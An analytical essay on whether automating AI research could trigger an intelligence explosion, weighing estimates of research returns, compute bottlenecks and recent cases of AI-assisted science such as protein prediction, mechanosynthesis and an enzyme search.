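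Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue for an intelligence explosion. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as much evolution as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains did not become steeply harder for natural selection to improve. Human civilisation then grew without anyone being able to redesign a brain. He called his summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified", and how hard brains were for natural selection to improve may differ greatly from how hard software is for a machine to improve. He kept the strong claim in full, and his remarks on unknown unknowns go further than anything in Chalmers.

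The reactor also illustrates Ord's main result, which concerns the *generation time*, his term for the time one trip round the loop takes. He shows that growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every new system takes at least three months to train, growth never reaches infinity, however large each improvement is. Growth may still be faster than exponential. For example, if a quantity *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A*, its logarithm grows exponentially, yet *A* is finite at every date.

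A fixed delay between generations is much less of an obstacle to Vinge's claim than to infinite growth in a finite time. If each generation took three months, there would be forty in ten years. If each one doubled software efficiency, the total gain would be about a trillionfold, which is Forethought's middle estimate of how much more software could improve.

### Bostrom's fraction

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of an intelligence explosion as a fraction:

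rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that human designers, working with roughly constant effort, had been doubling the capacity of machines every 18 months. Each doubling took about the same effort but added twice as many units as the one before, so recalcitrance must have been halving each time. Once a machine does its own design work, doubling its intelligence also doubles the design effort. The growth rate of intelligence, in units per month, then quadruples with each doubling, as in Solomonoff's equation. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

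Thorstad replies that the effort was never constant. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 had required an eighteenfold increase in research effort. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

That is true of the effort behind each doubling, but Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort behind each additional unit. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it grew about three-millionfold in those 43 years while the effort grew eighteenfold, so the effort behind each additional transistor fell enormously. The same figures give 21.5 doublings of output for about 4.2 doublings of effort, so *r* was about 5. Bostrom's assumption was wrong, but his model still runs away after the correction, though it grows a little more slowly.

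A better objection, from Thorstad, is that doubling a chip's transistors does not make it twice as good at engineering. Bloom's figures concern chips designed by people, who spent money on equipment as well as on thinking. The figures would describe a runaway only if doubling the transistors doubled the research a machine can do. Bostrom had no evidence that it would, but he kept the strong claim and considered a takeoff within days or months highly likely.

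### A continuous climb

The best-known case against a sudden jump is in *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that before anyone builds a system that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build a mediocre one, and companies will already be using it. The world will therefore already be changing faster when the excellent system appears, and that system will add only its improvement over the one just before it.

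Christiano also made a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so a four-year doubling would be a clear warning.

This does not make *r* low. An economy that doubled in four years, then two, then one, then six months would meet Christiano's condition and would be accelerating as fast as Yudkowsky's series. A critic could also reply that the last tasks to be automated matter most, because any work left to people limits the pace of research until it is automated too. But this is unlikely to take a laboratory by surprise, because research running several times faster would be hard to overlook.

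Christiano agreed that AI would eventually gain these capabilities but expected it to do so gradually. If he is right, feats that people thought impossible would become possible over some years, with less surprising ones coming first.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad concludes, for five reasons, that people should give very little credence to an intelligence explosion, so he effectively also drops the claim about impossible capabilities.

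He starts from the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he counts even sustained exponential growth as a strong assumption. As a warning about growth faster than exponential, he cites a 1960 model that fitted the history of world population very well but predicted an infinite population in 2026.

Exponential growth in AI software is no longer extraordinary, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. The numbers of researchers and computers also grew very fast in those years, so the claim that such progress would accelerate without that growth still needs unusual evidence.

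His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking. A defender can accept all of that and still expect research to accelerate if the machine workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. The chip industry shows that *r* can be well above 1 while ideas become much harder to find.

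Returns to research look far lower in other fields. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom's estimate corresponds to an *r* of about a third. At that rate, a thousand times as much research makes the economy only about ten times as productive. So a loop could run away in AI software and still speed up most of technology much less than you'd expect from the size of the new workforce.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. Davidson and three co-authors showed in an April 2026 working paper that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome the bottlenecks created by tasks that resist automation, but they had no data on which tasks those will be. Thorstad's fourth reason is physical constraints. The usual reply is that the known limits are far above the human level.

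The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to make this point in 2018. For decades the speed of computers grew exponentially, while the ratings of the best chess programs rose roughly in a straight line. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

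Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every ten years therefore multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent by ten in that time. Its progress is a straight line when measured by rating and an exponential curve when measured by odds, so whether its "intelligence" is growing linearly or exponentially depends on the scale.

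Cunningham and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking how much more research a better system gets done. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Here too, each tenfold increase in training computation adds the same amount, about 15 points. A runaway could still happen if those 15 points made research ten times as productive, but the acceleration would die out if they made it only twice as productive.

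### Estimates of *r* for software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected the available measurements for software in a Forethought report of March 2025 and thought the evidence somewhat favoured an *r* above 1. In a companion report that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a median *r* of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for anything from progress that soon slows down to progress that accelerates very rapidly.

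The most prominent recent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from historical data for three subfields of AI.

The formula for *k* shows how much these differences matter. The last column below assumes that machines do all the research and that the first doubling takes one year.

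| Source of the estimate | *r* | *k* | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, low end | 0.4 | 5.66 | about 18,000 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Ho and Whitfill, lowest subfield | 1.2 | 1.78 | 6.3 |
| Ho and Whitfill, highest subfield | 1.9 | 1.44 | 3.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, high end | 3.6 | 1.21 | 2.5 |
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | 5.2 | 1.14 | 2.3 |

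Uncertainty about *r* matters far more below 1 than above it. Raising *r* from 1.9 to 3.6 shortens the time needed by less than a year, while lowering it from 1 to 0.4 adds many thousands of years.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at Ho and Whitfill's levels after full automation, with no other bottleneck, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and the model is simple.

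Even with *r* below 1, progress could speed up considerably for a while. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands of people. If research effort has been tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, all past research on AI software amounts to about eleven months of work at the present rate. A workforce a thousand times larger could do a thousand times that much in another eleven months. With *r* at 0.5, that would make the software about 32 times more efficient, which is roughly three years of progress at the recent pace. The loop would then slow down, unless something else kept it going. This calculation assumes that the new researchers do not duplicate one another's work and have enough computers for their experiments.

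### Can a fixed stock of chips support the loop?

AI researchers use a lot of computing power to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other work. A million machine researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

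The dispute depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If small tests reliably show what will work in a large model, better software lets the same chips run more tests, which lead to still better software. But if researchers have to test near the largest scale, the chips are soon fully used and extra researchers have no way to run experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question in 2025 using AI companies' spending, but their answer changed depending on how large they assumed experiments must be. Chan and colleagues conclude that a runaway driven by software alone is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody yet knows whether they must.

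Improvements in algorithms may also depend on more computing power to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past progress in algorithms mainly helped very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case, in which capability equals the computing power *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of the algorithms, *A*. If *T* is 100, better algorithms help until *A* reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000. After that, they don't help until someone builds more computers.

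But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were expecting larger models every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds of algorithms. Past data can't easily separate these explanations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and compares their progress. They admit this would be expensive, and propose replacing human labour with AI labour to make it cheaper.

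If chips do limit the loop, it could still continue at the pace of chip production, because better AI earns money that buys more chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which is fast by ordinary standards, although factories and power stations take years to build. Such a runaway would look much more like Christiano's continuous climb than Yudkowsky's explosion.

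### The 15 per cent test

Cunningham and colleagues combine the evidence into a single condition. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year;
- the rise in capability from better software, which they put at 6.5 points on Epoch's index for each unit of growth (a factor of 2.72) in efficiency;
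- the rise in research effort from each additional point of capability, which nobody has measured well.

The first two numbers give 6.5, so the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

To get a rough estimate of the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, which scored 16 points less and had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers more recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026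 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. If the return to research is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the required figure falls from 15 per cent to about 8, and the fourfold estimate would be high enough to meet it. Recent points may also have added more than the average over all 16. If the last seven points had raised productivity from 1.4 times to 4 times, each would have added about 16 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also judge that AI has not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

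### What the laboratories report

The companies' own figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. All of the following are self-reported:

- Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.
- It says that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.
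- It says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, adds that OpenAI now reports that AI systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

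These figures are good evidence that the companies rely on AI much more than they did a year ago, but they reveal little about *r*. Writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries, and by Goodhart's law, lines of code become a less reliable measure once a company starts to celebrate them. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

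If the loop were already strong, progress should be speeding up, but Epoch's index does not clearly show that. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 it had found in data up to December 2025. Over roughly the same period, AI went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

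This doesn't settle the matter, because progress might have slowed without AI's help if the remaining ideas were harder. The effect of the newest systems would also take time to appear in finished AI models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point about delay with a mathematical model in which a "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. That number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid even if the number never passes 1.

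Specialists draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. Its report described some observers who expected full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. In a METR study published that August, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. He was forecasting automation, which could happen without lasting acceleration. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose title states that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "After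 All".

The recent papers predict less than Vinge did. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years. Chan and colleagues write that a runaway could bring benefits, including medical cures and perhaps atom-by-atom manufacturing, years or decades sooner than they would arrive at the present pace. This keeps the argument from speed but weakens the claim about impossible feats, because people already expect most of the things they list to be possible.

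Cunningham and colleagues also separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from *broad* ones, which are useful elsewhere in the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. A machine can try a change to its own code, measure the result within hours and keep what works, and much of mathematics can be checked just as quickly. A runaway could therefore make research in these fields thousands of times faster while biology was still limited by how fast cells grow.

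## How far can thinking replace experiment?

An experiment that requires growing cells can go no faster than the cells grow. If a machine could work out the result from existing data, it wouldn't have to wait for them, which would greatly weaken Kelly's complaint about "thinkism". Whether it can depends on the question, because people have already recorded enough data to answer some questions but none that bears on others.

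### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made the case for thinking in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star a second. People read the changes as ones and zeros. After about five hours they notice that the message nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid with 512 cells per row and 32 bits per cell. The changes stop after a month and a half, by which time the grid has 256 rows, or about half a megabyte of data.

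After physicists have studied the grid for ten years, two explanations survive. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern that develops step by step under simple rules. The first 128 bits of a second grid rule out the automaton. The third grid shows how the objects' motion changes, which forces a major revision of the theory. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected. By then, the physicists have worked out much of the physics of another universe from a few video frames.

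Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. He added that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if that frame also showed a bent blade of grass.

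He accepted that the available data limits how much can be inferred. On average, one bit of evidence can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits can at best single out one theory among a million. This limit is generous if the laws of physics take about 500 bits to write down, an estimate that one online commenter attributes to Yudkowsky, because a single grid contains more than 8,000 times as many bits. But he also noted that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with, and most of the bits in a picture of an apple have very little to do with gravity.

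A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He agreed that the first few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the points near its middle shift more than those near its edge, which is enough to guess that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that it is speeding up. Later frames add less and less, and many explanations of the acceleration fit all of them equally well:

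- every mass attracts every other mass, as Newton thought;
- the ground exerts a constant force on everything;
- objects have a hidden property, something like electric charge, that draws them to the ground;
- objects speed up by nature unless something stops them;
- the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship.

Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler theory, counts against Newton's explanation here. The explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in the picture. It also implies that two apples half a metre apart should attract each other, which the video doesn't show. By Newton's law, each apple would move about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) In three frames of ordinary video, it would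 move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

General relativity would be even harder to infer. For an apple falling near the ground, its predictions differ from those of Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion. The evidence for it came from Mercury's orbit, which drifts 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and from starlight that bends as it passes the sun. titotal had also deliberately misled his readers, because his pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics made by programs that contain neither theory.

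A defender in the comments replied that a theory's simplicity should be measured by how briefly it can be stated in natural mathematics. Einstein's equation fits on one line, and Newton's may look simpler only because people take flat space for granted. titotal granted that this might hold for someone who already knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but a webcam doesn't supply that knowledge. Another commenter pointed out that a complete theory must also explain how its laws produce these particular pixels, through a planet, an apple and a camera, which takes far longer to describe than the laws themselves. A mind that prefers short descriptions might therefore accept the wrong laws if they made the rest of the description shorter.

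Yudkowsky's sentence is defensible if read literally, since mathematicians invent geometries without any data. titotal argued against a stronger claim, that the machine would think general relativity fairly likely, and was right to reject it. The stronger claim is the useful one, because a machine that lists general relativity among thousands of rival theories doesn't know which one to build with. Yudkowsky is also right that people waste evidence, as they did with Fraunhofer's dark lines for more than forty years. But his own story shows the limits of thought more clearly than its moral does, since a planet of geniuses spent ten years unable to choose between two models until two minutes of new data settled the question.

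### Building with single molecules

Molecular machines are the standard example of something a superintelligence might design by thought alone. Drexler proposed them in 1981. His *molecular assemblers* would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and push them together, a process called *mechanosynthesis*. Based on his exploratory engineering, he expected desktop factories to perform millions of these steps a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer, and to be able to make more factories.

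The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between him and Drexler. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He argued that the atoms in a molecule are bonded to their neighbours, and that ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, work without fingers.

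Smalley took the ribosome as a concession. He wrote that ribosomes and enzymes work only in water, so an assembler like them could never make steel or a silicon crystal. (But chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents.) Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning arms instead of enzymes, and that an engineer could change the conditions if a reaction gave the wrong product. Smalley doubted that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. That was his best objection, and neither man could settle it by argument, because nobody had tried the reactions.

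In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal later reviewed the attempts. In the early 2000s the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration to build a molecular factory out of diamond-like materials, and all the publications it listed were theoretical. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair attached easily, but in four out of five simulated attempts the tool pulled it off again when it withdrew. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the same tool succeeded every time. It would take an experiment to find out which simulation was closer to the real success rate.

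Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months it had a few blurred images of the diamond surface. Diamond is so hard that when the microscope's tip lost its atomic shape, the team had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. This problem was not in any of the calculations. The team switched to silicon and did better, but it only moved atoms and did not add any. titotal concluded that the field was "fairly dead" and guessed that molecular factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

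Experimenters have since passed the first step, on silicon. Freitas and Merkle are among the many co-authors of three recent papers from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. In one of them, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual arrangement, in which a sharp tip of uncertain shape scans a flat surface. They placed molecules of known shape on the surface and used a broad, flat piece of silicon as the probe, so that each molecule scanned the probe and could also react with it. They removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials by mechanical movement alone, with no voltage.

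In May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, that they had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, removed two hydrogen atoms to mark the site, and brought up a molecule carrying the pair. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They drew an X with nine pairs, and in other runs added a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four atoms. Making two such chains side by side takes four steps, which each succeeded between 84 and 97 per cent of the time, so an attempt at all four would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent a step, a structure of a thousand pairs would almost never be free of mistakes without some way to correct errors. To have an even chance of placing a million pairs without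 a mistake, the failure rate would have to be below one in a million steps.

The third paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows that calculation helped when two bonds differed enough in strength. The team first used a molecule whose carbon pair hangs from a germanium atom. When it touches bare silicon and withdraws, either the bond to the germanium breaks or one on the silicon side does. The calculated strengths of the two carbon bonds were 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, too close for the theory to predict the outcome, so the team had to measure it. The molecule left its carbon behind in 54 per cent of trials. Blue and colleagues then replaced the germanium with carbon, which raised the first figure to 5.49. They expected the new molecule to keep its carbon and pull out a silicon atom, and it did so in all 163 trials. They also shortened the molecule's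 legs, so replacing the germanium may not fully explain the change.

These results refute Smalley's claim that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme and a liquid. The experiments took place in a vacuum, mostly at 4 degrees above absolute zero. But his list remains short, and the speed and reliability Drexler envisioned are still far off. All three papers come from the company that developed the method, so independent laboratories should repeat the work.

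titotal and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had argued in 2023 about whether a million superintelligences could do much better. Both were at least 95 per cent confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible. Kokotajlo guessed that they had about an even chance of inventing a powerful molecular factory within a few years. titotal thought they would fail, because human laboratories work at a human pace and automated ones would themselves take years to build. Neither had much to base a number on. The CBN papers give each some support. Turning the microscope round is the kind of idea that a better thinker might have had decades earlier, but someone still had to test the molecules one at a time.

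### The shapes of proteins

Proteins offer a better test, because scientists could check predicted shapes against measurements they had not yet published. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme could refold on its own, so the information about its shape must be in its sequence of amino acids. Working out the shape from the sequence looked hopeless, because even if each link of a 100-link chain could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. For decades, the only reliable way to find a protein's structure was to measure it, usually by growing crystals and firing X-rays at them, which could take months or years.

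Since 1994 researchers have held a contest every two years in which teams predict protein structures that others have measured but not released. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to a measurement. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold was nothing like a superintelligence, yet it made routine a calculation that people had presumed impossible.

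AlphaFold relied on experimental data rather than working from first principles. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had deposited in a public databank since 1971. Measuring them again would cost $17 billion, at a common estimate of $100,000 each. AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, which are in effect experimental data too, because natural selection has already filtered out changes that don't work. If two distant links in the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch, since a change in one makes up for a change in the other. AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives.

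In *That Alien Message*, people solve the aliens' version of protein folding with roughly a century of thought. Solving protein folding itself took a few years of thought, but it also relied on half a century of other people's measurements.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape, but not how the chain of amino acids folds into it or how the protein moves as it works. In its first survey of human proteins, it made confident predictions for only 58 per cent of the amino acids, partly because some stretches have no fixed shape. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data in 2023 and found that even some of the most confident ones were wrong in important details. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

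Designers now work backwards from a useful shape to a sequence that will fold into it. They used to screen thousands or even millions of candidates to find a protein that sticks to a chosen target. In 2025 the developers of the design program BindCraft reported that between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs worked, depending on the target. That year the company Chai Discovery tried at most 20 antibody designs against each of 52 targets, and reported at least one success for half of them. Computer design has reduced the number of experiments per success from thousands to a few dozen or fewer, but experiments are still needed, since half of Chai's targets yielded no successful design.

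It is harder to predict how small molecules such as drugs attach to proteins. In 2025 researchers tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs on this task and found that accuracy fell as the cases became less like those in the training data. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, said that its newer system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on difficult cases of this kind. If that holds up, better methods can get more out of the same data. The company has not released the system, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

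### An enzyme system found in 21 hours

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in which AI did the searching and people did the laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that scientists guided the search only in general terms, asking the company's Claude model to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, some 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for closer study. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short repeats next to two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein, a layout that resembles CRISPR.

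Biologists already knew the enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that the row of repeats and the second protein were new. Anthropic named the whole system ART. Its scientists then made the system in their laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that test, but its headline goes too far in calling ART a gene-editing tool, because nobody yet knows what ART does. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the paper.

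According to Anthropic, the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. But 950 agents working for 21 hours could add up to 20,000 hours of work, which would take one person about ten years full-time. The time saved therefore came more from running many agents at once than from efficient thinking.

A biologist at the University of Copenhagen disputes that Claude made the discovery on its own. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, he says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!* names him as Mestre and adds that his team had studied the system for four years and used Anthropic's models regularly for three. The team has not published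 its findings. Mestre worries that Anthropic may use such information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists have no access to that input.

Outsiders can't currently check either account. The DNA sequences were public, so Claude could have found the system without help from Copenhagen, but that doesn't prove it did. Anthropic could make the question less important by repeating the search on enzyme families that nobody is studying. If Claude keeps finding systems like ART there, a leak would not explain them. For now, the case supports the argument from speed better than the argument from search. If Mestre is right, people had not overlooked ART, and a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable system.

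### Closing the loop

Other projects feed the results of each experiment back to the AI, which then chooses the next one. In May 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported on Robin, a group of AI agents looking for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed drugs that might help cells in the retina clear debris. Human scientists tested the drugs on cells. Robin analysed the results and suggested a second round, which pointed to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already in use in Japan. The project took about two and a half months. The drug had an effect in cells, but only a clinical trial can show whether it saves patients' sight.

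In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported automating more of the loop. They connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply, using a method that relies on the contents of broken-up cells, so nothing has to grow. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5. After six rounds and about 36,000 mixtures, the cost had fallen 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 a gram. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines, and nobody knows yet how well the recipes work for other proteins.

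GPT-5 did not replace experiments in this case. It ran about 6,000 in each round, far more than a human team would normally attempt, and it could do so because each one was small, cheap and quick. The steps in these cases sped up very unevenly:

| Case | What became much faster | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Predicting the shape of a protein with many known relatives | Learning how it moves and what it does in a cell |
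| Protein design | Finding a few promising candidates | Making them, testing them and running clinical trials |
| ART | Searching 200,000 genes | Finding out what the system is for |
| Robin | Reading papers, choosing drugs and analysing results | Treating cells, and any trial in patients |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Choosing, mixing and measuring recipes | The reactions themselves |

### How few experiments are enough

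Yudkowsky's limit on what one bit can do also applies to experiments. Suppose 1,000 explanations are equally likely and each experiment answers one yes-or-no question. Someone who tests them one by one will need about 500 experiments on average. A perfect thinker can choose questions that split the remaining explanations in half, and will need about ten. If each experiment takes six months and the next depends on its result, those ten take five years, however fast the thinker is. An experiment with 32 distinguishable results could provide as much information as five yes-or-no experiments, so a clever mind could get by with two and finish in a year, but it could not find the right explanation without any experiments.

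Existing data can reduce the number of new experiments needed to zero by ruling out the wrong explanations in advance. Half a century of measured structures did roughly this for proteins with many relatives. Fast, accurate simulation can do the same, as can a formal proof checked by computer. Where the data don't exist and nobody can simulate the system well enough, an intelligence can work out which experiment to run next, but it still needs the experiment to get the result. No database records what ART does in an infected bacterium, so someone will have to infect bacteria to find out.
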